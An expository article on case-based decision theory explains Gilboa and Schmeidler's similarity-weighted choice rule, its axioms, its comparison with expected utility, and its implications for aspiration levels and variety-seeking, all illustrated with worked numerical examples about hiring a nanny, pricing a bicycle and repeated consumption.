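# Case-based and similarity-based decision theory: how grouping options into classes shapes choice and learning

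## Choosing when the possible outcomes cannot be listed

Case-based decision theory is a model of choice under uncertainty in which a person judges an option by how similar options turned out in similar situations. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set it out in *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995). In the standard model, expected utility theory, a person lists everything that might happen and gives each possibility a probability. In a related group of models from game theory and psychology, people sort options into categories and keep one estimate of how well the options in each category turn out. Both alternatives use experience instead of a list of possibilities, and both depend on judgements of similarity.

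### The table behind expected utility

To apply expected utility theory, a person draws up a table. Each row is an act the person could choose, and each column is a state, a full description of the relevant circumstances outside the person's control. Each state has a probability, and each cell holds a utility, a number for how much the person values the result of that act in that state. The person multiplies each utility by the probability of its state, adds the products in each row and picks the act with the highest total. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3, carrying an umbrella has a utility of 6 in the rain and 8 in the dry, and leaving it at home has utilities of 0 and 10. Carrying it scores 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4 and leaving it scores 7.0, so the person carries the umbrella.

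Hiring a nanny, one of Gilboa and Schmeidler's own examples, is less obliging. The acts are plain enough: hire this candidate or that one. But a nanny may turn out to be negligent or dishonest, or the child may dislike a perfectly competent one, and a parent who has never employed anybody will not think of half of what could go wrong. The states are harder still, because a state has to settle how every candidate would perform, including the ones the parent turns away. With three candidates and four ways for each to turn out there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 states. With five candidates and ten ways there are 100,000. For just two candidates, Ruth and Vera, and two ways of turning out, the table begins like this:

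| | Both reliable | Only Ruth reliable | Only Vera reliable | Both careless | Something the parent has not thought of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Hire Ruth | 8 | 8 | −6 | −6 | ? |
| Hire Vera | 7 | −6 | 7 | −6 | ? |

The parent can supply the utilities in the first four columns, but she has neither frequencies nor a theory of how nannies behave from which to derive the probabilities. She cannot complete the last column, because even if she set aside a probability of, say, 0.2 for surprises, she could not put a utility on a result she is unable to describe.

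A state space can always be constructed on paper by defining a state as any assignment of results to acts, and a person forced to bet would reveal some probabilities. But this does not plausibly describe how anyone hires a nanny, or give the person hiring a reason to trust the numbers. The psychologist and economist Rahul Bhui makes the same point in *Case-Based Decision Neuroscience* about choosing a new restaurant, where a diner is more likely to recall meals at roughly similar places than to estimate distributions over the quality of food and service. He also notes that Leonard Savage, who gave the standard theory its best-known axioms in 1954, had in mind a limited domain, the "small world" in which knowledge is plentiful. The criticism of expected utility theory is limited too, since it does not apply to problems like roulette, where the outcomes and probabilities are known. The publisher's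 description of Gilboa and Schmeidler (2001), *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, offers case-based theory for problems in which states and probabilities are neither given nor easy to construct.

### Recalling cases or keeping a record

The parent does have experience, her own and whatever she can gather from other people. In *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) write a case as a triple (q, a, r), where q is a problem, a is the act someone chose in it, and r is the result. The problem is the part of the situation outside the chooser's control, such as having two toddlers and a job with late shifts. The act is the alternative chosen, such as hiring a particular student. A memory is the finite set of cases the decision maker can draw on.

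A similarity function assigns each past case a number for how much it counts in the current decision. It may compare problems only, or problems and acts together. Sometimes only the second version makes sense. For example, driving on the left in New York may resemble driving on the right in London, though neither the cities nor the acts match when compared separately. Gilboa and Schmeidler also describe a shopper looking at a product he has never bought. He has eaten other things from the same producer, and it would be odd if that experience didn't affect his choice.

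The shopper is close to using a category, or similarity class, which is a set of options that a person treats as interchangeable when learning what they are worth. A shopper who remembers only a single score for the brand, and not which jar was the good one, has a category record. Someone who recalls cases one by one can give the same jar a lot of weight in one purchase and little in the next, which is no longer possible once the results are combined into a single score.

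The difference can reverse a choice. Suppose the parent has previously hired three students and two agency nannies, and that a utility of zero means a result she considers neither good nor bad. Ruth is a student and Vera comes from the agency. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the similarity between students and agency nannies is zero.

| Past hire | Category | Utility | Similarity to Ruth | Similarity to Vera |
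|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | student | 8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Tom | student | −4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Lea | student | −4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mrs Hall | agency | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mrs Brandt | agency | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

If she recalls the cases one by one and weights each utility by similarity, Ruth scores 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 = 6.4 and Vera scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.0, so she hires Ruth. If she keeps only an average for each category, students score (8 − 4 − 4)/3 = 0 and agency nannies score 2, so she hires Vera. The choice reverses because Ruth is very similar to Nina and hardly similar to Tom or Lea, and the average for students leaves out these differences in similarity. Adding in one calculation and averaging in the other does not explain the reversal, because dividing Ruth's score by her total similarity of 1.1 still gives her 5.8 against Vera's 2.0.

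Whether the parent should use that fact depends on how Ruth and Nina are alike. If both are training as paediatric nurses, the category average leaves out the most useful thing the parent knows. If they merely have the same accent, the 6.4 rests on one lucky hire, and the category average is safer. People do rely on irrelevant similarities. Bhui cites a 1981 experiment in which Thomas Gilovich asked sportswriters and football coaches to predict the success of fictitious young players. A player who had won an award named after a famous professional got higher ratings when the professional had played in the same position.

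### Similarity as distance

The similarities in the table were assumed. Psychologists have two standard ways of deriving such numbers. The older, geometric one treats each thing as a point in a space of attributes and makes similarity fall with distance. For example, if a third candidate, Iris, scores 3 for experience and 4 for strictness on scales from 0 to 10, and a former sitter, Olga, scores 6 and 8, the straight-line distance between them is √((6 − 3)² + (8 − 4)²) = 5.

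The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that similarity decays exponentially with distance, s = e^(−d/b), where d is the distance and b sets how quickly similarity fades. With b = 5, Olga's similarity to Iris is e^(−1), or about 0.37. A sitter twice as far away would have a similarity of about 0.14. Each additional five points of distance multiplies similarity by about 0.37, so near cases get much more weight than distant ones, whose weight is small but still positive.

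Shepard supported the exponential shape with an argument as well as data. As Shepard and Kannappan (1990) restate it in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, a person who learns that one thing has some consequence assumes that it lies in a region of things with that consequence, but does not know the region's location, size or shape. In one dimension, suppose the region is an interval of length L, equally likely to lie anywhere that covers the first thing. It also covers a second thing at distance d with probability 1 − d/L, or zero if d is larger than L. The person does not know L, so they average this probability over possible lengths. As d grows, the shortest intervals are the first to stop covering both things, so the average falls steeply and then flattens. If the lengths have the density L e^(−L/b)/b², the average equals e^(−d/b) exactly, and a range of other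 assumptions give something close.

Shepard's evidence came from small sets of simple stimuli such as geometric shapes, colours, phonemes and Morse code signals. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) tested the law on photographs, 120 each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They used 214,200 existing ratings of how similar two pictures were. They also asked 2,406 people how likely it was that the animal in one picture had a certain made-up enzyme if the animal in another had it, and collected 390,819 answers. An exponential curve fitted well, with an average correlation of 0.96 between model and data after a correction for noise in the ratings.

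The fit is slightly circular, because the researchers computed the distances from the same judgements that the curve then had to fit. But the scaling method assumes only that similarity falls as distance grows, not what shape the fall takes, so the shape is a finding. More flexible curves overlapped a good deal with the exponential one, so the exponential is a good description but perhaps not the only one.

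The correlation between average similarity ratings and average answers to the enzyme question matters more for a theory of choice. It was 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and only 0.36 for vegetables. A decision maker needs to judge whether what was true of one case will be true of another, and similarity tracks that judgement more closely in some categories than in others.

### Similarity as shared and distinct features

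Colours and tones can be represented well in a space with a few dimensions, but faces, countries and personalities cannot, according to *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977). The same is surely true of nannies. The psychologist Amos Tversky also doubted that similarity behaves like distance. Distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that the direct way from one point to another is never longer than a detour through a third. So if a is close to b and b is close to c, then a and c cannot be very far apart. Yet Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, while Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

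Tversky's alternative, the contrast model, describes each object by a set of features. If A and B are the feature sets of objects a and b, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

Here A ∩ B contains the features that a and b share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are non-negative weights. Tversky derived the formula from assumptions about how people order pairs by similarity, much as economists derive utility from assumptions about preference. One assumption is that adding shared features or removing distinctive ones raises similarity. Another is that when pairs match on one of the three components, the level at which they match does not affect their order. Tversky acknowledged that any test of these assumptions also tests the experimenter's list of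 features.

Suppose Iris and Olga share three features: both are students, both cook, and both have first-aid training. Only Iris can drive, and only Olga speaks French, plays the piano and lives next door. If every feature counts as one and θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of Iris to Olga is 3 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.6. Tversky's ratio model, a variant, divides the shared part by the sum of all three parts, which gives 3/(3 + 0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.68. Its values always lie between 0 and 1, so they are easier to use as weights. The geometric measure gave 0.37 for the same two women. Both figures depend on which attributes somebody chose to record and on parameters that only data could fix, so neither is the true similarity.

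In the other direction, the similarity of Olga to Iris is 3 − 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, a quarter of the similarity of Iris to Olga. A distance cannot behave like this, because it is the same in both directions. Tversky's explanation is that people attend mainly to the subject of a comparison, the a in "a is like b", so a's distinct features count for more than b's. When α is larger than β, an object with few prominent features is more similar to an object with many than the other way round.

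Tversky's data support this. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the sentence "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse, and in each of the 21 pairs he tried, most students put the less prominent country first. Ratings showed the same asymmetry, which suggests it is more than a habit of phrasing. When two groups of 77 rated the same pairs in opposite orders on a 20-point scale, the average rating was higher with the prominent country second. The asymmetry also appeared in a task without sentences. People saw two block letters flashed one after the other, one of them a standard they knew in advance. They wrongly called the letters identical 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter (as E contains F), and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard. Tversky still thought symmetry was a useful approximation in many contexts.

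Someone choosing by past cases naturally compares the problem at hand to a remembered case, rather than the reverse. If so, an old case loses little weight for vivid details that the new problem lacks, and a famous precedent can seem relevant to almost any problem.

### Where the approach comes from

Gilboa and Schmeidler open their 2001 book with a 1748 passage by David Hume that includes the sentence "From causes which appear similar we expect similar effects." Hume took this to be the sum of all conclusions from experience. A more immediate source was case-based reasoning, a line of artificial intelligence research that Roger Schank and his students at Yale began in the early 1980s. Case-based reasoning programs store solved problems and, given a new one, retrieve similar cases, reuse and revise their solutions, and store the result. Bhui describes Clavier, a system at the aircraft maker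 Lockheed that recommended how to arrange composite parts in a pressurised oven. Engineers did not fully understand how the oven heated, and the designs kept changing, so they never had an identical precedent. Adapted old layouts still worked well, even with a small stock of cases. Gilboa and Schmeidler turned the idea into a theory of choice in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, which takes cases as primitive and gives axioms for a rule that adds up an act's past utilities, each weighted by similarity. They proposed only that decision-making under uncertainty is "at least partly" case-based.

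## Scoring an act by similar past cases

The rule in *Case-Based Decision Theory* fits on one line. A person with memory M who faces a new problem p gives each act a the score

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) u(r),

adding over the cases (q, a, r) in M, which are the cases in which she chose a. Here s(p, q) is the similarity of the past problem q to the present one, and u(r) is the utility of the result. She then picks the act with the highest score.

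Suppose a parent needs somebody for tonight, when she has a late shift and her toddler has a fever. She can ring an agency, ask a neighbour or ask a student she knows. She remembers six earlier evenings:

| Past evening | Act | Utility | Similarity to tonight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Tuesday | agency | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Late shift, toddler well | agency | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Late shift, toddler ill | agency | −2 | 0.9 | −1.8 |
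| Family wedding | neighbour | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Short errand, toddler ill | neighbour | 4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Ordinary Saturday | student | 8 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

The agency scores 1.2, the neighbour 3.8 and the student 3.2, so she asks the neighbour. The student gave her the best single evening, but that was a Saturday with a healthy child, which has a similarity of only 0.4 to tonight. A utility of zero is her aspiration level, the result she would count as neither a success nor a failure.

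Each act gets its score only from its own cases, an assumption called act separability. The abstract of the 1992 working paper version of *Case-Based Decision Theory* lists this among the crucial differences from expected utility theory, because any two acts have completely separate histories, whereas in expected utility theory every act has a payoff in every state. If the agency's evening with the ill toddler had gone well, with a utility of 5 instead of −2, the agency's score would rise to 7.5 and the other two scores would not change. Leaving them unchanged is reasonable if the evening went badly because the agency sent a careless sitter. But if it went badly because feverish toddlers scream at everyone, it is bad news about every option for tonight, and under the rule it still counts against the agency alone.

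### What the axioms assume

Gilboa and Schmeidler defend the rule with a theorem. If a person's choices satisfy five axioms, there is a similarity function for which she always chooses as if maximising U. Contiggiani, Delbianco and Tohmé (2021) restate the axioms in *A Graph-based Similarity Function for CBDT*, writing each act as a row of utilities with one entry per remembered problem and a zero wherever the person did something else. The agency's row is (4, 3, −2, 0, 0, 0), the neighbour's is (0, 0, 0, 5, 4, 0) and the student's is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 8). Two rows are compatible if no problem has a non-zero entry in both. The rows of her actual results must be compatible because she could choose only one act each evening. The axioms concern how she would rank such rows, including rows of results that never happened.

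1. Comparability: she can rank two rows if they are compatible, and only then.
2. Monotonicity: if one of two compatible rows is at least as high as the other in every entry, she likes it at least as much. This is a weak demand, since compatible rows have no non-zero entries in common. It means only that an act with no result below zero is at least as good as an act with no result above zero.
3. Continuity: tiny changes in the results do not reverse a clear preference.
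4. Separability: if she likes row x at least as much as y, and z at least as much as w, then she likes x + z at least as much as y + w, as long as the two sums are compatible.
5. Similarity invariance: if her choices given one memory show that one past problem counts, say, twice as much as another for the present problem, it also counts twice as much given any other memory that contains both.

Separability produces the additive form, because it lets the decision maker judge a long record by splitting it into pieces, judging each piece and adding up the results. Together with continuity, it implies that the utility she obtained in each past problem is multiplied by a fixed weight, which is the similarity. Without the fifth axiom, her weights could differ from one memory to another, and there would be no single similarity function.

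The parent could plausibly violate separability. Suppose three past evenings are equally similar to tonight. She slightly prefers an agency with a result of −2 on the first evening to a neighbour with −3 on the second, and her preference is the same if the agency's −2 fell on the third evening instead. Separability lets us add the two comparisons, so she should prefer an agency with −2 on each of two evenings to a neighbour with −6 on one. But she may prefer the neighbour, because she thinks that anyone can have one terrible night, whereas two failures are a pattern. In that case, no similarity-weighted sum describes her preferences. In their 1997 paper, Gilboa and Schmeidler call the corresponding axiom sensible in some cases but concede that it may fail in others, and they decline to present it as "a canon of rationality".

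### Reading similarity off choices

The theorem derives similarity from preferences, which means an observer infers how similar two evenings are from what the parent would choose, without asking her. Suppose she is indifferent between a neighbour whose only past result was a 4 on evening q₁ and a student whose only past result was a 6 on evening q₂. Under the rule, 4 × s(p, q₁) = 6 × s(p, q₂), so q₁ counts one and a half times as much as q₂ for tonight's decision. Economists infer subjective probability in the same way, from the bets a person would accept.

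Similarity here means the weight a past case carries in her choice, which may differ from the number she would give on a rating scale. Only the ratios between similarities matter, because doubling every s(p, q) doubles every score and changes no decision. These ratios also constrain her other choices. For example, if evening q₁ counts one and a half times as much as q₂, she must also be indifferent between a 2 on q₁ and a 3 on q₂.

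The five axioms do not require similarity to be symmetric, which fits Tversky's evidence that people's similarity judgements are often asymmetric. Contiggiani and colleagues report that Gilboa and Schmeidler found the exact condition under which a symmetric function is possible. For any three problems p, m and r, multiplying the similarities of p to m, m to r and r to p must give the same product as multiplying those of p to r, r to m and m to p. The condition involves loops because the scale of the weights is arbitrary for each new problem. Each problem's scale enters both products once, so it cancels out.

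The observations needed to identify a similarity function are mostly hypothetical. Every real decision adds a case to memory, so nobody can observe the same person choosing twice with the same past cases. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002), in *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory*, point out that one actual sequence of choices will therefore rarely be enough. The theory has to assume that a person can also say what she would do if her past had been different.

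### Deriving utility too

The results 4 and 6 in the indifference above were already utilities. The 1995 and 1997 axioms add results together, which makes sense only if the numbers measure how much the person values those results. Amounts of money may not, because a second thousand euros is often worth less to someone than the first. When it is, adding up euros mispredicts her choices even if she follows the case-based rule perfectly. Results such as "the children slept but the kitchen flooded" cannot be added at all.

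Gilboa and colleagues therefore derive similarity and utility from the same choices. Their first method measures differences in utility by trading off one past case against another. Say the parent records results as hours of work she got done. She starts out indifferent between the agency and the neighbour. Then she imagines that the agency's result on one past evening had been two hours instead of none, and finds that a certain improvement in the neighbour's record restores the indifference. Starting from another point of indifference, she finds that raising the agency's result from two hours to five calls for exactly the same improvement in the neighbour's record. Both increases in the agency's hours offset the same thing, and the similarity of that evening is the same both times, so

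u(2 hours) − u(0 hours) = u(5 hours) − u(2 hours).

If no work done is the neutral result, with utility u = 0, and two hours has utility 1, then five hours has utility 2. Repeating this measurement for other results gives the whole utility function up to a choice of unit. The main axiom, tradeoff consistency, is that two such measurements, made with different past cases or different acts, never contradict each other. The theorem also requires at least three past cases that bear differently on the two acts, and enough possible results that, in each of these cases, some result would always restore indifference. With more than two acts, it requires further conditions to prevent circular preferences, and in 2002 nobody knew the weakest conditions that would suffice.

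In the other method, the person only pairs past circumstances with past results and imagines each combination occurring any number of times, including never. She doesn't have to imagine results she has never had. Gilboa and colleagues note that people who have never experienced starvation or long unemployment may be unable to imagine them. To illustrate the method, they suggest that President Clinton might have opposed the American intervention in Bosnia if the Gulf War had never taken place, or if losses like those of the Marines in Lebanon had occurred many times.

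Two of the axioms in this version are useful for judging the rule. Under the combination axiom, a person who prefers a to b given one set of cases, and also given a second set, prefers a to b given both sets together. Under the Archimedean axiom, if one set of cases favours a, enough repetitions of it outweigh any other set. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a voter comparing two candidates, one of whom has performed well many times but has a single conviction for embezzlement. A voter who puts integrity first will not choose that candidate, however many good performances are added. They call this attitude quite reasonable, but the Archimedean axiom rules it out.

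### Adding or averaging

A sum grows with the number of cases. Suppose all similarities equal 1. An act the person tried ten times, with a utility of 1 each time, scores 10. An act she tried once, with a utility of 8, scores 8 and loses. If she uses the similarity-weighted average instead,

V(a) = Σ s(p, q) u(r) / Σ s(p, q),

the scores are 1 and 8, and the choice is reversed. Gilboa and Schmeidler treat the average as a variation on their theory in their 2001 book. It would also have changed tonight's decision, since the neighbour averages 3.8/0.9, or about 4.2, and the student, with only one case, averages 8.

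Averaging wrongly ranks one barely relevant success above a long, relevant record of moderate ones. The student's average would still be 8 if her one Saturday had a similarity of 0.01 to tonight, because the similarity cancels when an act has only one case. In the sum, that Saturday would contribute only 0.08.

The sum has the opposite fault. If the ten results were −1 each and the single result −8, the sum would favour the act with the disaster over the act with ten small disappointments, because −8 is greater than −10. A person who wants to know how tonight will go has little reason to mark an act down because she has used it often. The sum also overcounts when cases are not independent. Ten good evenings with the same sitter may be closer to one piece of evidence about the agency than to ten.

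Whether to use a sum or an average depends on what the score is for. In a survey of case-based decision theory, Eichberger and Guerdjikova (2020) use a sum when an employer compares job candidates by their references, with each past job adding to a candidate's support. They use an average when a physician estimates the chance that a treatment will work from the records of similar patients, since a frequency must lie between 0 and 1 and a sum of successes can exceed 1. The average therefore suits a forecast of what one more use of an act will bring, provided there are enough relevant cases to make the forecast meaningful. The sum is easier to defend when the amount of evidence should itself count, for example when a person would rather rely on an act she has found acceptable many times than on one that did well in a single lucky trial.

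The average also violates the combination axiom. Suppose the parent has used both the agency and the neighbour on ten evenings, all equally similar to tonight:

| | Agency | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 1 evening with utility 10 | 9 evenings with utility 9 |
| Weekends | 9 evenings with utility 2 | 1 evening with utility 1 |
| Average over all ten | 2.8 | 8.2 |

The agency has the higher average on both weekdays and weekends, but a much lower average overall. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, arises because the neighbour mostly came on weekdays, when evenings went well whoever was there. Sums can't reverse in this way, because an act with the higher sum on both weekdays and weekends also has the higher sum overall. The neighbour still has the higher sum, though, by 82 to 28, because her nine good weekdays add up to 81. Neither rule corrects for her easier evenings.

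### Learning from similar acts

Under the original rule, an act that someone has never tried scores zero because she has no cases of it. An act she tried with neutral results gets the same score. Gilboa and Schmeidler found this implausible. In one of their examples, a woman wants to buy a house, and some of the houses on offer are in a neighbourhood where she used to own one. She has never lived in any of the houses on offer, so they all score zero, and the rule implies that she should be as willing to buy in a neighbourhood she doesn't know as in her old one.

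The problem is worse when acts differ in quantity or price, because then almost every possible act is new. The 1997 extension replaces the similarity of problems with the similarity of problem-act pairs:

U(a) = Σ s((p, a), (q, b)) u(r),

where the sum now runs over all cases (q, b, r) in memory, whichever act b the person chose. Consider someone selling a used bicycle who has sold similar ones before. She asked €100 for the first and sold it, with a utility of 3. She asked €140 for the second and sold it, with a utility of 5. She asked €200 for the third and found no buyer, which was worth −2 to her. Now she is considering €120, €150 and €190, none of which she has tried. Assume that the similarity between two offers falls in a straight line from 1 at the same price to 0 at prices €50 or more apart.

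| New price | Similarity to €100 (utility 3) | Similarity to €140 (utility 5) | Similarity to €200 (utility −2) | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €120 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| €150 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| €190 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.6 | −2.0 |

The original rule gives all three prices a score of zero. With act similarity, most of the failure at €200 counts against €190, and €120 scores highest because two past sales support it. Averaging ranks €150 highest because it is close to the more profitable of those sales, so the choice between adding and averaging again affects the result.

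Gilboa and Schmeidler also consider avoiding act similarity by treating each possible purchase as a separate problem with only two acts, to buy or not to buy. They think this is unintuitive when someone is comparing many options at once.

The extension gives up act separability, so laboratory violations of that assumption would count against the 1995 rule but not against this one. It also needs different axioms, because an act's own results no longer include everything relevant to it. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore start from the person's ranking of acts under every possible set of results in her memory. Additivity now means that if she prefers a to b under each of two sets of results, she also prefers a to b when the two sets are added together case by case. If all past results were neutral, she must be indifferent between all acts. A further axiom, diversity, requires that for any four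 acts and any order of them, some set of past results would lead her to rank them in that order.

Gilboa and Schmeidler show with counterexamples that the theorem fails without the technical requirement of diversity. But diversity poorly fits some of the cases that motivated the extension. For example, a trader may rank selling 200 shares between selling 100 and selling 300, whatever happened in the past. Diversity rules this out as soon as she has a fourth act to choose from.

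Choices also determine the similarities less precisely than in the original model, where they determined ratios of similarities. Adding the same amount to every act's similarity to a past case changes all the scores equally, so choices reveal only the differences between acts in their similarity to that case. The seller's behaviour therefore cannot establish a statement such as "€150 is not at all similar to €200".

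### Translating the rule into expected utility

The case-based rule and expected utility both multiply utilities by weights and add the results, and each can be turned into the other. In the umbrella decision from the beginning, the chance of rain is 0.3. Suppose the person has four imaginary cases: carrying the umbrella on a rainy day (utility 6) and on a dry day (8), and leaving it at home on a rainy day (0) and on a dry day (10). If today's similarity is 0.3 to the rainy day and 0.7 to the dry day, the case-based scores are 7.4 for carrying the umbrella and 7.0 for leaving it, the same as the two expected utilities.

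In the other direction, suppose the parent believes that tonight will turn out like one of her six remembered evenings. The six similarities add up to 3.1, so she gives each evening a probability equal to its similarity divided by 3.1. She assigns each act the utility it had on the evenings when she chose it and zero on the others. Each act's expected utility is then its case-based score divided by 3.1, or about 0.4 for the agency, 1.2 for the neighbour and 1.0 for the student, so she still asks the neighbour.

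Akihiko Matsui's *Expected Utility and Case-Based Reasoning* (2000) works out a general equivalence between expected utility theory and case-based decision theory. As Radoc summarises it in *Colour Coded Decisions* (2024), the two theories predict the same behaviour if the set of problems is well specified, the outcome of every act in every problem is recorded, and similarity functions correspond to systems of conditional beliefs. A system of conditional beliefs describes what a person would believe after each thing she might observe.

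These are strong conditions. The umbrella translation needed a result for both acts on the same rainy day, but no real memory contains both, because a person either carried the umbrella that day or did not. The parent's translation relied on the odd belief that an act would have had a neutral result on every evening when she didn't choose it. That translation also covers only one night. By tomorrow she has a seventh case, which adds a new state, whereas someone who updates probabilities in the standard way has all the states from the start. To imitate a whole series of case-based choices, she would need initial beliefs about every history of results she might experience.

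Still, Gilboa and Schmeidler concede in *Conceptual Foundations*, a chapter of their 2001 book, that expected utility theory could probably account for any application of case-based theory, given a rich enough state space and elaborate enough beliefs. They add that case-based theory can imitate expected utility theory if memory includes enough hypothetical cases.

This makes the case-based theory look hard to refute. Radoc objects that the theory leaves the similarity function unspecified, and that two people in the same situation may have different similarity functions. After almost any single choice, an observer can find similarities that explain it. If the parent had asked the student, he could say that tonight resembles that Saturday more than he thought.

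The objection is correct about single choices, but several choices together can contradict the theory. The parent in the earlier example was indifferent between a 4 on evening q₁ and a 6 on evening q₂. If she also strictly prefers a 3 on q₂ to a 2 on q₁, no similarity function fits both answers. Gilboa and Schmeidler say that one purpose of axioms is to turn a theory into claims about observable choices that could turn out false. The test is weaker if the observer must also infer utility, since a curved utility function might explain both answers, so more choices are needed to detect a violation. Expected utility theory has the same weakness when the observer is free to choose the beliefs. In practice, either theory becomes testable once somebody fixes its free part before looking at the choices, for example by choosing attributes and a formula for similarity.

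Gilboa and Schmeidler respond to the equivalence by treating the two theories as languages for different kinds of ignorance. They write in the book that they want a framework for choices that existing models do not fit naturally, and that they are not trying to improve expected utility theory where states or probabilities describe the situation. They call their own theory "just as idealized" as the others. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour, it is reasonable to choose the one that requires less invention. In the umbrella example, the table of states is short and the imaginary cases add nothing. Someone hiring a nanny already has the cases in her memory but would have to make up the states and probabilities.

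In places, the book goes further, arguing that reasoning by analogy is more basic than reasoning by probabilities or rules, and that people derive both from it. The equivalence result neither supports nor undermines this claim about where probabilities come from.

In *Correlation Neglect and Case-Based Decisions*, Radoc, Sugden and Turocy (2019) conjecture that people also reason from cases when they could work out the probabilities from what they have observed, and that this can lead them to violate expected utility theory. They note that most experiments have used problems about which expected utility theory makes no predictions, because Gilboa and Schmeidler meant case-based decision theory for problems with unknown states.

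## Aspiration levels and repeated choice

In expected utility theory, the zero point of utility is arbitrary. Adding 10 to all four utilities in the umbrella example raises both acts' scores by 10, because the probabilities add up to 1, and the person still carries the umbrella. Under the case-based sum, the zero point can change the decision, because some acts have more cases, or more similar ones, than others. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, show this by writing the aspiration level H into the rule:

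U(a) = Σ s(p, q) [u(r) − H].

Raising the aspiration level H by one point lowers an act's score by the total similarity of its cases. For the parent who needed somebody tonight, that total is 1.8 for the agency, 0.9 for the neighbour and 0.4 for the student.

| Aspiration level | Agency | Neighbour | Student | Someone new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −2.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0 |
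| 9 | −15.0 | −4.3 | −0.4 | 0 |

Her six remembered evenings are the same in every row. She asks the neighbour when her aspiration level is 0, asks the student when it is 2, and tries someone new when it is 9, since an act without cases always scores zero. If she used the similarity-weighted average, a higher aspiration level would lower the scores of all three familiar acts equally, so it could only affect whether she tries someone new.

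### Staying with an act or switching

Suppose a person faces the same problem every day, so that all similarities are 1, and chooses between two acts with constant utilities. Measured from her aspiration level, act A has a utility of 1 and act B a utility of 3. On the first day both scores are 0, so her choice is arbitrary. If she picks A, its score rises to 1 while B's stays at 0, so she picks A again. A's score keeps rising by 1 each day, and she never finds out that B is better. If she had picked B first, she would have kept choosing B forever.

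The economist Herbert Simon used the term satisficing for settling on an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. In *Case-Based Decision Theory*, satisficing follows from the formula without a separate assumption, though it differs a little from Simon's version. In his 1955 account, as the laboratory study *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation* summarises it, the aspiration level sorts results into successes and failures. The case-based rule also counts how large each success or failure was and adds them up, so if A yields 1 a day for ten days and then −1 a day, the person may put up with eleven bad days before she tries B.

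Now let A have a utility of −1 and B a utility of −2, so that both disappoint her. If she chooses A whenever the scores are tied, the first six days go like this:

| Day | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | B |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | A |
| 4 | −2 | −2 | A |
| 5 | −3 | −2 | B |
| 6 | −3 | −4 | A |

After the sixth day both scores are −4, and the pattern repeats. She uses A two thirds of the time and B one third. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Cumulative Utility Consumer Theory*, prove the general result: if every act has a negative utility, the long-run share of act i is

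f(i) = (1/|u(i)|) / Σ (1/|u(j)|),

where the sum runs over all acts j. The proof is short. She always uses the act with the highest score, so the gap between two scores can never grow larger than the effect of a single use. Over many days this gap becomes negligible compared with the scores themselves, so the number of uses times the utility per use must be nearly the same for every act. An act that disappoints her twice as much therefore gets half as many uses.

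### Variety in consumption

Someone who knows exactly what A and B yield may still have a reason to use B. Gilboa and Schmeidler apply the formula to small, repeated purchases, such as daily meals, where memory has a different role. The consumer has nothing left to learn about the dishes, but having eaten one changes how much she wants it. Each use makes a product more attractive if its utility is positive, as with a habit, and less attractive if its utility is negative, as with boredom.

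Negative utilities need not mean that the decision maker is unhappy. Gilboa and Schmeidler give the example of a listener who plays *Don Giovanni* three times as often as *Turandot*, which gives the operas utilities of −1 and −3 respectively. They suggest that zero here is better seen as a "bliss point" than as a standard the operas fail to reach. Conversely, someone who always buys the same headache pills is satisficed in the model's sense but hardly happy.

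As usual, a product's share falls when its price rises. If two products have utilities of −2 and −3, the consumer buys them 60% and 40% of the time. If a price rise lowers the second product's utility to −4, its share falls to about 33%. Gilboa and Schmeidler also show that the switching consumer ends up with the same shares as a standard consumer who maximises ½ Σ u(i) f(i)² over all possible shares. With negative utilities this function is concave, so a mixture is best. The switching consumer reaches it without planning, by picking the product with the highest score each day.

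Similarity between products changes how often a person chooses each one. Suppose someone finds beef, chicken and fish equally good and tires of each equally fast. If the three are not similar, she eats each a third of the time. If beef and chicken are so alike that eating one makes her just as tired of the other, she eats fish half the time and beef or chicken the other half.

The model is easy to refute because its utilities are constant. If A's utility is −1 and B's is −2, for example, the consumer can never choose B twice in a row. In *Cumulative Discrete Choice*, Gilboa and Pazgal (2001) let the utility of each use vary randomly and prove that the shares still converge with probability 1. They had earlier tested a version of the model on supermarket scanner data for crackers, yogurts and catsups in a working paper, *History Dependent Brand Switching* (1995). This version predicted purchases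 significantly better than a restricted one in which shoppers recalled only the last brand they had bought. The result is evidence that older purchases matter, but not that shoppers add up past satisfaction.

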